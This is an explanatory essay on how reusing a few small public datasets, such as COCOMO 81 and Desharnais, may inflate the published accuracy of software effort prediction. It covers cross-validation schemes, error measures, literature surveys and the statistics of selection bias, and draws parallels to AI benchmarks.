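# Overfitting to a shared dataset: what software effort prediction shows about AI benchmarks

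## Software effort prediction and the basics of held-out testing

Software effort prediction means estimating how much work a software project will need, usually in person-hours or person-months, from facts available early on, such as the program's expected size, the team's experience, and the programming language. A manager who underestimates may run over budget or have to cancel the project, while overestimating ties up money that other work could have used. Researchers have proposed formal methods for the task since the 1970s. To compare these methods, they need finished projects whose actual effort was recorded.

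Few such records are public, so many research groups have tested their methods on the same handful of datasets. A method can look accurate on one of these datasets because it predicts effort well, or because its designers, or those of earlier methods, fitted their work to those particular projects. The same doubt applies to AI research, where many groups score their models on a few public benchmarks. To find out whether reusing datasets has inflated the published accuracy of effort prediction, one has to separate its effect from those of several other faults that also make scores too high.

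### The shared datasets

A company learns the true effort of a project only when the project is over, so months or years of work yield one row of data. Bosu and MacDonell (2019), in *Experience*, a quality review of 13 effort datasets, describe firms that are reluctant to share this data because they fear that competitors will get it or that it will make them look bad. Researchers who do get access often have to sign non-disclosure agreements that stop them from publishing the data, so others can't repeat the study.

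The best-known dataset exists because one engineer, Barry Boehm, had unusual access to project data. In 1976 a general manager at TRW, an American aerospace contractor, complained to Boehm that he was signing software proposals of over $50 million each and that nobody could explain why the figure was not $30 million or $100 million. According to *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016), Boehm's team built a first model from TRW's experts and records. Boehm then added later TRW projects and about 35 more he had gathered through university and commercial courses. The 63 projects that could be published appeared with his COCOMO model ("constructive cost model") in a 1981 book.

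| Dataset | Projects | Where the projects come from | When they ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO 81 | 63 | TRW and Boehm's course contacts | 1970–1980 |
| NASA93 | 93 | five NASA development centres | 1971–1987 |
| Desharnais | 81 (77 complete) | ten organisations in Canada | 1983–1988 |
| Maxwell | 62 or 63 | one Finnish commercial bank | started 1985–1993 |
| Kitchenham | 145 | Computer Sciences Corporation, a multinational contractor | 1994–1999 |
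| China | 499 | unknown | unknown |

Most of these details come from Bosu and MacDonell, and some are less certain than they look in a table. Four Desharnais projects have missing values, so most studies use the other 77. Bosu and MacDonell count 62 projects in Maxwell, while Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) count 63 in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* China is the largest of the six datasets, and nobody seems to know where it came from. When Bosu and MacDonell asked Tim Menzies, who oversees the public PROMISE archive of software-engineering data, he replied that he had received the file in April 2010 with no background information.

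Other public sets are smaller still. Ten of the 13 that Bosu and MacDonell reviewed hold fewer than 100 projects, and one holds 12. Shape of Code's *Repo of software estimation datasets*, a blog post announcing a new public collection, requires at least 24 rows for inclusion and complains that most datasets in research papers are tiny. Some files are much larger, but many of them have one row for each task within a project, and predicting effort for a task is a different problem from predicting it for a whole project.

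The main alternative is a licensed collection from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), which began gathering project records in 1997, according to Deng and MacDonell's *Maximising data retention from the ISBSG repository*. The collection had 7,518 projects in its March 2016 release, and ISBSG's *Development & Enhancement Repository Demographics* (2025) reports 13,147 by September 2025. Users pay for access through ISBSG's *data subscription*. ISBSG still has to encourage companies to contribute, and its *How to submit data* (2026) offers a free benchmark report, valued at 5,000 Australian dollars, in return for project records.

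The collection is large, but it still has other problems. Submitters leave many fields blank. Team size, for example, is recorded for only 4,882 of the 13,147 projects. Contributors in the Netherlands and Spain supplied nearly half of the projects. Deng and MacDonell found that some researchers had discarded large parts of the data because they doubted its quality and completeness. According to Bosu and MacDonell, most studies model fewer than 800 records.

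So researchers still use the small public datasets. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) uses Kitchenham, Desharnais, China and Maxwell. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) tests graph neural networks, a recent kind of machine learning, on datasets including NASA93 and Desharnais. None of the six datasets in the table has a project known to be later than 1999.

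### Three kinds of model

A *parametric* model fixes the form of the equation in advance and leaves only some numbers to set. The COCOMO II version, released in 2000, reads:

effort = a × (product of 17 effort multipliers) × KLOC^(b + 0.01 × sum of 5 scale factors)

KLOC is the size in thousands of lines of code, and effort is measured in months of 152 working hours. The multipliers represent things like the analysts' skill or the required reliability, and an average ("nominal") rating leaves the estimate unchanged. The scale factors, such as the maturity of the development process, act on the exponent, so they matter more as projects grow. Boehm and his colleagues set the values using 161 projects, with a = 2.94 and b = 0.91 as defaults. With every rating at nominal, the model estimates about 465 months of work for a program of 100,000 lines and about 1,000 for one of 200,000 lines, a little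 more than double. A company with its own records can adjust a and b to fit them, which is called local calibration.

*Regression on the logarithm of size* has coefficients estimated from the dataset. Effort figures are skewed. Among the 77 complete Desharnais projects, the median is 3,542 person-hours, the mean 5,046 and the maximum 23,940. The few very large projects would strongly influence a straight line fitted to the raw figures, and taking logarithms reduces that influence. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, as Whigham, Owen and MacDonell (2015) point out in *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation*, so ordinary linear regression can fit a multiplicative rule. The model is log(effort) = β₀ + β₁ × log(size), which means that effort is a constant times size to the power β₁.

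*Estimation by analogy* finds the past projects most similar to the new one and averages their recorded efforts, without using an equation for effort. Christopher Schofield built a software tool for this, ANGEL, as part of his thesis. A typical version rescales each attribute so that none dominates, computes the distance from the new project to every old one, and takes the nearest one, two or three. The researcher chooses how many neighbours to use, which attributes to count and how to weight them. Menzies and colleagues, for example, combine three neighbours as (3a + 2b + c)/6, where a is the effort of the closest project, b that of the second closest and c that of the third.

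### Held-out testing on six projects

An effort model needs to be accurate on projects that do not exist yet, and nobody can observe that accuracy. *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell, 2012) therefore treats any test score as an estimate of it. Researchers get this estimate by withholding some finished projects from the model and then using it to predict their effort. This step is vital when datasets are small. Menzies and colleagues note that a standard COCOMO model has 24 parameters and that their datasets had between 17 and 93 projects, so a fitted model might match almost anything, including noise.

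Six invented projects, listed here in the order they finished, are enough to show the main ways of doing held-out testing. Function points measure a program's size by what it does for its users, not by its lines of code.

| Project | Size (function points) | Effort (person-months) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 220 | 20 |
| C | 120 | 14 |
| D | 430 | 52 |
| E | 200 | 24 |
| F | 310 | 30 |

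The simplest form of analogy predicts that a project will take the same effort as the project on file closest in size. If all six projects are on file and the researcher asks for the effort of A, the closest project is A itself, so the prediction is A's actual effort, 10, and the error is zero. The same happens for the other five, so the method gets a perfect score just by looking up efforts it already has on file.

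*Leave-one-out* removes one project at a time and predicts its effort from the other five. When A is removed, its nearest neighbour is C, so the prediction is 14 and the error is 4. D's nearest neighbour is F, so the prediction is 30 and the error is 22. The six errors, from A to F, are 4, 4, 4, 22, 4 and 10, and their average is 8 person-months.

*k-fold cross-validation* divides the data at random into k parts and hides one part at a time. With k = 3, each part here is a pair. If the pairs are A and E, C and F, and B and D, the average error is again 8. If they are A and F, B and E, and C and D, it is 10, because B and E are each other's nearest neighbour and are now hidden together. Only the random division has changed, so researchers often repeat the procedure with new divisions and average the results.

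Leave-one-out does not depend on a random split, since there is only one way to divide the data. *An empirical evaluation of ensemble adjustment methods for analogy-based effort estimation* (2017) gives this repeatability as the main reason for using it, and adds that leave-one-out estimates have lower bias but higher variance than k-fold estimates. The field has no agreed scheme. Some effort studies test on ten projects at a time, and Whigham and colleagues suggest this is probably because an early study in 1987 did so.

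Now suppose the researcher must choose between using one neighbour and averaging two. Leave-one-out gives an average error of 8.0 for one neighbour and 10.2 for two, so the researcher chooses one. Reporting 8.0 as the accuracy of the tuned method would use the same six errors both to choose the setting and to evaluate it. *A Survey on Data-driven Software Vulnerability Assessment and Prioritization* (2021), which covers a related branch of software engineering, points out that cross-validation uses every case for training at some point, so no hidden test set remains for the model that performed best.

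*Nested cross-validation* repeats the choice of setting inside each split, so the project set aside plays no part in it. With E set aside, leave-one-out on the remaining five projects gives an average error of 8.6 for two neighbours and 10.0 for one. The method therefore predicts E from its two nearest projects, B and C, and gets 17 where the truth is 24, an error of 7 instead of the 4 it got with one neighbour. When any of the other five projects is set aside, one neighbour still has the lower inner error. The overall average error rises from 8.0 to 8.5 months because the method now has to choose the setting without seeing the answer, as it would on a real project.

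Every step that learns from data, including the rescaling of attributes, should use only the training rows. Ihsine and Ihsine randomly split each dataset 100 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. They learn all scaling, category coding and logarithmic transformations from the training rows alone, and choose the weights for combining their models by five-fold cross-validation within those rows.

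None of these schemes takes into account when projects finished. Leave-one-out predicted D from F, but F finished after D, so nobody estimating D could have known F's final effort. *Time-ordered validation* predicts each project only from those that were already complete. Sigweni, Shepperd and Turchi (2016), in *Realistic Assessment of Software Effort Estimation Models*, use a version called grow-one-at-a-time, starting with the three oldest cases. In the toy set, D is predicted first, from A, B and C; the nearest is B, and the error is 32. D then joins the file, and E is predicted next, with an error of 4. F comes last, with an error of 10. The average error is 15.3, compared with 12.0 under leave-one-out for the same three projects.

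A variant that needs less computation splits the data once by date. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), which predicts the effort of individual tasks, sorts them by creation date, trains on the oldest 60%, tunes on the next 20% and tests on the newest 20%. Ihsine and Ihsine train on the 58 Desharnais projects that finished by 1986 and test on the 19 that finished in 1987 or 1988. They could do this only for Desharnais because, they write, their other three datasets have no dates. Bosu and MacDonell, however, report start dates for Kitchenham and start years for Maxwell, so the copies in circulation probably differ. Splitting by completion year is also imprecise, because a project that finished in 1986 may still have been under way when a test project began.

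### Measures of error

The average error in the toy example is the *mean absolute residual*, or MAR: the average of |actual − estimate|, in the units of the thing predicted. For many years effort researchers preferred the *mean magnitude of relative error*, MMRE, which divides each error by the actual value before averaging:

MMRE = average of |actual − estimate| / actual

This is fairer in one respect, since an error of 10 months matters more on a small project than on a large one, but it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. Shepperd and MacDonell illustrate this with two projects. One took 10 units of effort and was estimated at 100, while the other took 100 and was estimated at 10. Both estimates are off by 90 units and by a factor of ten, yet the relative error is 900% for the overestimate and 90% for the underestimate. As long as estimates are positive, the relative error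 of an underestimate can't exceed 100%, while that of an overestimate has no upper limit. A method that usually guesses low will therefore tend to score better on MMRE. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) had already argued that plain residuals behave better than ratios of estimate to actual. Ihsine and Ihsine instead measure errors on the logarithmic scale, where the two errors in the example count the same.

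MAR has its own drawback. An average error of 8 person-months is excellent for a dataset of huge projects and useless for one of tiny projects, so the figure cannot be compared across datasets. Shepperd and MacDonell's answer is *standardised accuracy*:

SA = (1 − MAR / MAR of random guessing) × 100

Random guessing means predicting, for each project, the actual effort of another project picked at random, and averaging the error over many rounds, typically 1,000. A perfect method scores 100, one that only matches guessing scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. In the toy set, the average difference in effort between two projects is 17.5 person-months, which is the expected error of random guessing. Leave-one-out with one neighbour has a MAR of 8, so its SA is about 54. Its MMRE is 30%.

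Langdon, Dolado and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Mean Absolute Error of Baseline Predictor, MARP0*, observed that this definition rules out some correct guesses, which makes guessing look slightly worse than it is and the method under test slightly better. If a guesser may also draw the project's own value, the score in the toy example falls from 54 to 45. With 77 projects, the difference is about one point at most.

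Small datasets also make it easy to score above zero by luck. In 1,000 rounds of guessing on Desharnais, Shepperd and MacDonell found that one round in twenty reached an SA of 13.9 or better. On a set of 16 telecommunications projects, one in twenty reached 26 or better. A modest positive score on so few projects is therefore weak evidence that a method predicts better than guessing.

### Six reasons why a published score can be too high

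Suppose a paper reports an SA of 60 for a method, and a company that adopts it gets 40. At least six problems could explain the drop, alone or together, and only some involve many people sharing one dataset.

The crudest fault is *scoring on training data*. The nearest-neighbour method did this when it had all six projects on file, and its error was zero. Partial versions are harder to spot, for example when a researcher looks at all the projects to pick the most useful attributes and only then splits the projects into training and test parts. This kind of fault would do the same damage on a dataset nobody had used before.

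*Selection bias* is the overestimate of performance that comes from reporting the best of several noisy scores. Each score reflects both skill and luck, and the best one was usually luckier than average. In the toy set, choosing between just two settings produced the gap between 8.0 and 8.5. The bias can be much larger when an author tries fifty variants, or when fifty groups each try one and readers remember the best result.

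*Adaptive overfitting* occurs only when researchers use a model's test score to design the next model, then test that one on the same cases. Over the years, the designs come to reflect information about the test cases, even if every paper keeps its training and test projects properly apart. Nested cross-validation does not prevent this, because it governs only the choices the computer makes within one study. A researcher who picks analogy with three neighbours because earlier papers reported good results for it on Desharnais, and then tests it on Desharnais, has already used the test set. Adaptive overfitting is the cause most closely tied to reuse and the hardest to see in any one publication.

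*Contamination* is the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. Language models learn from vast collections of text, which may include benchmark questions. A small case in effort prediction involves COCOMO II, whose values came from a pool of projects that includes the 63 in COCOMO 81. A test that holds out one of those 63 therefore still uses values derived partly from it. Menzies and colleagues applied COCOMO II to four datasets and measured its error as a percentage of the error of random guessing. The median was 3% on COCOMO 81 and between 13% and 34% on the three datasets with no overlap. The overlap probably helped. But a regression tree, which learned only from the other projects in each dataset, also did best on COCOMO 81, with 13% there against 14% to 46% elsewhere, so those projects may simply be easier to predict.

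A correctly measured score can also mislead when the new cases to which someone applies it differ from the test cases, either because conditions have changed or because the dataset never resembled the new cases. This difference is called *distribution shift*. For example, an accuracy measured on Canadian projects of the 1980s may hold only for projects like those. Shepperd and MacDonell point out that effort datasets are not random samples, and that authors rarely say which population they have in mind. Shift can easily be mistaken for overfitting, since in both cases a method does well on the old data and worse on the new.

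The remaining cause is *a faulty measure or faulty code*. MMRE is the standard example of a faulty measure, because it can rank the wrong method first even when every calculation is correct. Errors in handling the data can be worse. The China file contains a column, N_effort, that is a transformed copy of the effort to be predicted, and an analyst who carelessly leaves it among the inputs will get superb results. The Telecom dataset has 18 projects and four attributes, but only the number of files is available when a manager has to make the estimate, so a model that uses the other three depends on information its user will not have.

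## Surveys of the effort-prediction literature

Adaptive overfitting can only have inflated the published accuracy of effort prediction if many researchers tested their methods on the same projects and knew the earlier scores. Several reviewers have counted how often researchers used each dataset. Others have counted which methods predicted most accurately, and the results conflict so much that researchers began studying the disagreement itself.

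### How often researchers used the same projects

Mair, Shepperd and Jørgensen (2005), in *An Analysis of Data Sets Used to Train and Validate Cost Prediction Systems*, searched three software engineering journals from 1980 onwards for papers that compared prediction methods on project data. They found 50 papers and 74 different datasets. But some well-known public datasets, which tended to be among the oldest, came up repeatedly, and they worried that these had too much influence on the field's conclusions. Bosu and MacDonell, who drew on this survey to choose datasets for their own review, name the four most used as COCOMO 81, Desharnais, Albrecht (24 IBM projects from the 1970s) and Kemerer (15 projects from an American consulting firm).

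For a broader survey, *A Systematic Review of Software Development Cost Estimation Studies*, Jørgensen and Shepperd (2007) searched more than 100 journals issue by issue, up to April 2004, and found 304 relevant papers in 76 of them. Twelve papers had used COCOMO 81 since 1995, a small share of the 304, although that total includes older papers and many that tested no method. Jørgensen and Shepperd concluded that researchers choose a dataset more because it is available than because it resembles current projects. They also wrote that very few papers paid any attention to the properties of the data, a criticism they applied to "most of our own".

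Dataset reuse looks heavier in machine-learning research. *Systematic literature review of machine learning based software development effort estimation models* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2012) reviewed two decades of studies. *A systematic literature review of software effort prediction using machine learning methods* (Ali and Gravino, 2019) reviewed 75 studies published between 1991 and 2017. The counts below come from *Software effort estimation is mostly fake research*, a hostile post on the blog Shape of Code that summarises both reviews.

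| Dataset | Papers in the 2012 review (1991–2010) | Papers in the 2019 review (1991–2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Desharnais | 24 | 14 |
| COCOMO | 19 | 16 |
| ISBSG | 17 | 16 |
| NASA | not in the top three | 17 |

Ali and Gravino name NASA as the widely used dataset, and the 17 papers would be 23% of their 75, which matches the percentage in the post. The two columns cannot be added because the periods overlap and some papers probably appear in both. They are also poor evidence that researchers moved from Desharnais to NASA, since the 2012 reviewers searched more sources. Still, in each review, between a fifth and a third of the studies used the most popular dataset.

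Research on agile projects, which teams plan and build in short cycles, has its own small datasets. A 2020 review described by Shape of Code found 73 papers on estimating agile work. Nine of them used the most popular dataset, which has 21 rows.

Counting papers understates how often researchers have tested methods on these projects. In a master's thesis at West Virginia University, *Evaluation Bias in Effort Estimation*, Jalali (2008) tried 312 combinations of methods on COCOMO 81 and NASA93. In a survey, the thesis would count as one use of each dataset.

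Trials on live projects would be a good check on accuracy measured this way, but they are rare. In a draft of their review, Jørgensen and Shepperd counted 166 papers (55%) that evaluated a method on records of past projects and 11 (4%) that evaluated one in real use. They found no detailed study of how companies apply formal models. They concluded in the draft that no real-life evidence in the journals showed that any estimation method improved accuracy.

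### The quality of the shared data

When many groups use the same file, they all inherit its faults. Bosu and MacDonell checked their 13 datasets for errors, gaps, age and missing documentation. Some of the problems they found are easy to fix once noticed. Some copies of Desharnais have the labels of two size columns swapped, so that adjusted function points appear as unadjusted ones. Simple arithmetic reveals the mistake, but researchers have kept using the faulty copies.

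Five of the 13 datasets have missing values, with no common way of marking them. A missing value is a question mark in Kitchenham, a zero in Albrecht, −1 in Desharnais and, apparently, a blank in China. A program that reads −1 as a number will treat a Desharnais team's unknown experience as a negative amount.

All 13 datasets also contain projects with unusually high effort. These outliers make up from 3% of the 38 projects in the Finnish dataset to 17% of the 12 Turkish projects in SDR. A method's score on SDR can depend heavily on how well it happens to predict the two outliers.

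Wrong values are harder to find than missing ones. Bosu and MacDonell sorted the projects in each dataset into classes by effort, trained a decision tree to predict the class from the other attributes, and treated each wrong prediction as a sign of a noisy record. This gave 6% noise for COCOMO 81, 18% for Desharnais and 50% for the Finnish dataset. They offer these figures only as a guide, and the figures may be too unreliable even for that. A tree can misclassify a project because its recorded effort is wrong, but also because effort is hard to predict or because the dataset is too small to learn from, as the Finnish dataset may be with 38 projects. The smaller datasets did tend to have higher noise estimates.

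It is usually impossible to check any of this against the original records. Only five of the 13 datasets came with any information about their origin, and for most of those five that was little more than a contact or donor. Later papers also introduced errors. Some say Desharnais came from one Canadian software house, although its projects came from ten organisations. A researcher who believed them could use it as single-company data in a comparison with multi-company data.

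Random errors like these would mostly make a method look worse, since no model can predict a typing mistake. But they can inflate reported results indirectly, because the noisier the scores are, the more a researcher gains by trying many methods and reporting the best one.

### Contradictory verdicts

The table below shows reviewers' tallies of the winners in published comparisons. The first row comes from a 2004 review by Magne Jørgensen, the middle row from figures reported by Jørgensen and Shepperd, and the last row from a 2007 review by Barbara Kitchenham and two colleagues.

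| Comparison | Studies | First did better | Second did better | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement or formal models | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Regression or analogy | 20 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Data from the same company or from other companies | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The first two rows are roughly what one would expect if the rival approaches were equally good and chance decided most of the comparisons, or if each approach suited different kinds of project. The results in the third row conflict less than they seem to, because no study found other companies' data to be better, and a study with few projects can easily miss a real advantage for local data. All three tallies also count a study of 15 projects the same as one of several hundred.

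A researcher who reads only part of this literature can get a much clearer picture than the whole supports. Jørgensen and Shepperd give the example of an earlier paper of Shepperd's, which said that researchers using analogy generally got encouraging results. It cited six studies, three of them by one of its own authors. The full set of 20 relevant studies was evenly split, as the table shows.

*Conclusion instability* is the tendency of rankings to change with the dataset, the split or the accuracy measure. It can arise without overfitting to a shared dataset. In one comparison of 90 predictors, a nearest-neighbour method moved from 12th place to 62nd when the researchers took logarithms of the data instead of grouping the values into three bins. Fitting the COCOMO equation to twenty random samples, each containing two thirds of the projects in NASA93, also produced widely different coefficients,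 some of which changed sign.

Authors also spend more time debugging and tuning their own method than the older ones they compare it with, so one paper after another reports that its new method is the best. This form of selection bias would occur even if each author had a private dataset.

### Two stable rankings with different winners

Some researchers think poor evaluation causes most of the instability. In a thesis, Jalali blamed the statistical tests in earlier work, which assumed that errors follow a regular distribution. Effort errors don't, because a few projects produce enormous ones. Jalali instead used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the errors and so limits the influence of extreme values. The ranking of methods then became much steadier. The four best of the 312 combinations were all versions of local calibration of the COCOMO equation, and they beat several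 more complicated methods.

A later version of this work compared 158 methods and again found four that were consistently better than the rest. The result held for three measures of error, data from two sources, and hundreds of random subsets drawn with four random seeds. The paper recommends trying the few good candidates on local data and keeping the one that does best there. It does not claim to have found a single method that is best for all data.

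This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on a lucky split, but weaker evidence that it would hold on new projects, because the hundreds of subsets reuse the same projects from two sources. If local calibration happens to suit those projects, it will win in nearly every subset. Local calibration also had an advantage on COCOMO 81, since Boehm calibrated the original model on that dataset and local calibration keeps most of his values.

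Keung, Kocaguneli and Menzies (2013), in *Finding conclusion stability for selecting the best effort predictor in software effort estimation*, tested 90 predictors on 20 datasets with seven performance measures. They too reported a stable ranking, but with regression trees and analogy-based methods at the top. Both results can be right, because local calibration needs COCOMO's ratings, which datasets such as Desharnais and Maxwell don't have. Even so, the two studies would lead a manager to choose different methods. The 20 datasets aren't all independent, since they come from 11 sources. Those sources include COCOMO 81, NASA93 and Desharnais, so this ranking also rests on projects that researchers had already used many times.

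### Accuracy over time and publication bias

No survey seems to have followed the reported error on one dataset from year to year, though that would be more informative about overfitting than any of these tallies. Reviewers have usually averaged accuracy by type of method. For example, *Software Effort Estimation Accuracy Prediction of Machine Learning Techniques* (Mahmood, Kama and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 studies of single methods with 14 studies of ensembles, which combine several methods, and concluded that ensembles are usually more accurate. It also quotes average MMREs from Wen and colleagues of 37% for neural networks and 51% for case-based reasoning, a form of analogy. These averages mix datasets and years, so they can't show whether scores on a single dataset, such as Desharnais, improved as more people used it.

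Steady improvement on the Desharnais dataset might reflect better methods rather than overfitting. Comparing the trend with results on little-used data would help to distinguish the two.

The 2016 study by Menzies and colleagues is the nearest thing to a check on progress. On data in the COCOMO format, they got the best predictions from COCOMO II, which was 16 years old, despite decades of work on alternatives. If later methods were as much better as their inventors reported, one of them should have predicted more accurately. The result is consistent with many published gains being illusory, but it doesn't identify the cause. There are also reasons for caution: Boehm co-wrote the study, COCOMO II had already drawn on some of the test projects, and the finding covers only one format of data.

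Publication bias could account for much of the same evidence. Suppose fifty groups each collect their own projects, test one new method, and publish only if it beats regression. The published accuracies would be too high and different methods would look best in different papers, even though nobody had reused a dataset. Jørgensen and Shepperd list unpublished disappointing results among the threats to their own review, and they say that measuring the effect would take a different kind of study. A first step would be to compare published accuracy on heavily used datasets with accuracy on datasets that appear in only one paper. Publication bias should raise accuracy on both kinds of dataset, while adaptive overfitting should raise it only on the heavily used ones. The two kinds would have to be similarly hard to predict, which is difficult to arrange with so few datasets.

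Adaptive overfitting requires that earlier results reach later designers, and there is some evidence that they could have. In a random sample of 30 papers, Jørgensen and Shepperd found that 70% cited estimation research from the journal *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. But a citation does not show whether an author chose or changed a method because of its score on COCOMO 81 or Desharnais.

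## Statistical theory of choosing and reusing a test set

Probability theory gives a rough estimate of how much of a published accuracy is luck, which surveys cannot show. The estimate depends on the number of test cases, the number of methods that researchers tried, and how they chose them. The calculations are simplest when each answer is either right or wrong, as is usual in AI benchmarks, but they also work for effort prediction with a few changes.

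### Sampling error and the best of 20

Suppose a system would correctly answer 70% of all questions of some kind, and a benchmark contains 200 of those questions picked at random. The system will rarely score exactly 70% on it. The typical size of the deviation is called the *standard error*:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. For p = 0.7 and n = 200, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. About two thirds of such tests would score the system between 66.8% and 73.2%, and about one in twenty would be off by more than 6.4 points. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is just under half a point. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because it shrinks with the square root of n.

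Suppose 20 systems take the 200-question test, each with a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors. Their average score will be close to 70%, but people usually report the best one. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 6 points too high. The system's developers would publish 76%, but it would score about 70% on new questions. On a 10,000-question test, the best score would be only about 0.9 points too high.

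| Equally good systems | Winner's luck, in standard errors | Points too high on 200 questions | Points too high on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of systems. Going from 20 systems to 1,000 does not even double it.

Assuming that the systems' luck is independent overstates the bias, because systems tend to fail on the same hard questions. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, each system's luck can be split into a part shared by all the systems and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which system wins. The system's own part has a fraction 1 − ρ of the variance, so the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls from 6 points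 to about 1.9.

A correlation of 0.9 is high, though. If two systems are each 70% accurate, it means that one is right and the other wrong on only about 8 of the 200 questions, compared with 84 if their mistakes were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against the 62% expected from independent mistakes. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would reduce the 6 points to about 3.8. Correlations near 0.9 are more plausible when a developer tries 20 slightly different versions of one model.

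The calculation also assumes that the systems are equally good, which is when luck matters most. If one of the 20 were 15 points better than the rest, it would nearly always win, and its score would be about right on average.

### The same calculation for effort data

In effort prediction the score is an average error, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by √n. In one reanalysis of published results, an analogy-based method had a mean absolute residual (MAR) of 2,265 person-hours on the 77 complete Desharnais projects, and the absolute errors had a standard deviation of 2,664 person-hours. The standard error is therefore about 304 person-hours, or 13% of the MAR.

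If 20 methods were equally accurate on projects of this kind, with a correlation of 0.7 between their scores, the one with the best score would have a MAR about 1.87 × 304 × √0.3 = 310 hours too low. It would look about 14% better than it is. With 100 methods, it would look about 18% better.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the correlation of 0.7 is a guess. Some correlation is certain, since almost any method will have a large error on a project that took far more effort than its size suggests. With a correlation of 0.9 the 14% becomes 8%, and with 0.5 it becomes 18%. The normal distribution is also a rough approximation, because a few projects produce enormous errors. Still, a method that comes out 10% ahead of the average of 20 methods on Desharnais may be no better than the others.

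This inflation is selection bias, not adaptive overfitting, because nobody in the example has to know anyone else's results.

### Tuning inside cross-validation

Automatic tuning picks the best of many scores. In the six-project example, choosing between one neighbour and two by leave-one-out gave an error of 8.0, while nested cross-validation gave 8.5. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) measured how large this gap can get in data with no real pattern to learn.

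They generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes. Every sample had 6,000 random numbers standing in for gene activity, unrelated to the class, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new samples. They then tuned a classifier called shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the class whose average it most resembles. A setting controls how many genes count, and they kept the value with the lowest error in 10-fold cross-validation. That lowest error averaged 37.8%, but on 20,000 new samples the tuned classifiers were wrong 50.0% of the time. A support vector machine, another type of classifier, had a cross-validation error of 41.7% after tuning, and its true error was also 50%. For both classifiers, the estimate was more than 20 points too low on over a fifth of the datasets.

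The bias came from taking the lowest cross-validation error estimate, even though each estimate was computed on properly held-out samples. Varma and Simon illustrate this with K equally good settings, where each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest is too low is 1 − (1/2)^K, which is about 97% for five settings.

Nested cross-validation removes most of this bias. Varma and Simon repeated the entire search for each sample they set aside, using only the other 39. On the random data, the nested error estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%. On data where ten genes differed between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%.

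Both nested estimates are slightly pessimistic, and Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That cannot explain the result on random data, where a classifier is wrong half the time whether it trains on 39 samples or 40. A more likely reason is that removing a sample moves the average of its class away from it, so the other class looks a little closer than it should.

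*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first distinguishing, in 1974, between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

Effort datasets have far fewer attributes than 6,000, so the bias there is probably smaller. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied a more ordinary case, using 13 benchmark datasets and a classifier with only two settings to tune. They compared tuning once on all the data before cross-validation with tuning separately inside each fold. Tuning beforehand gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.2.

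The differences between rival methods are often as small as those biases. Cawley and Talbot also compared three classifiers with all the tuning done properly. On seven of the 13 datasets, the bias from tuning beforehand was larger than the gap between the best and worst classifiers. An author who tunes outside the folds could therefore beat one who tunes inside them without having a better method.

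They found a subtler bias in a procedure that a dozen papers had used with these datasets. Each dataset came with a standard set of training and test splits, usually 100. Researchers tuned on each of the first five, then used the median value of each setting on every split. This made one of the three classifiers look significantly better than the other two, although a fair comparison had shown almost no difference. Some training cases in the first five splits were test cases in others, but this reuse can't explain all of the bias, which remained in a simulation where the training and test sets had no cases in common. The median of five searches varies less than the result of a single search, so the researchers were testing better settings than a user with one training set would find.

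Long searches can also make the method itself worse. In another simulation, Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each. The average cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then started to rise, because the search was fitting chance patterns in the sample.

### The margin of error in cross-validation

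The standard error of 304 hours assumes the 77 errors are independent, but errors from cross-validation are not. In 10-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their cases. Each project is in nine of the ten training sets, so one unusual project affects nine of the ten models, and it is also a test case for the tenth.

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proved that no formula can estimate the variance of a k-fold score without bias for every kind of data. That variance depends on how much a single error varies and how strongly errors vary together, both within a fold and between folds. One run of cross-validation does not contain enough information to separate these three quantities. If the overlap between training sets pushes all the errors up together, the result looks exactly like that of a less accurate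 method. Repeating the procedure with new random divisions averages out the luck of the division, but every repetition uses the same 77 projects.

The usual margin of error tends to be too small. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) showed that standard confidence intervals can contain the true error far less often than they should. It proposes a version of nested cross-validation that estimates the variance instead of tuning the model, and in many of its examples the resulting intervals were about right. The true standard error on Desharnais could therefore be well above 304 hours, and a significance test based on the usual formula would report too many differences between methods.

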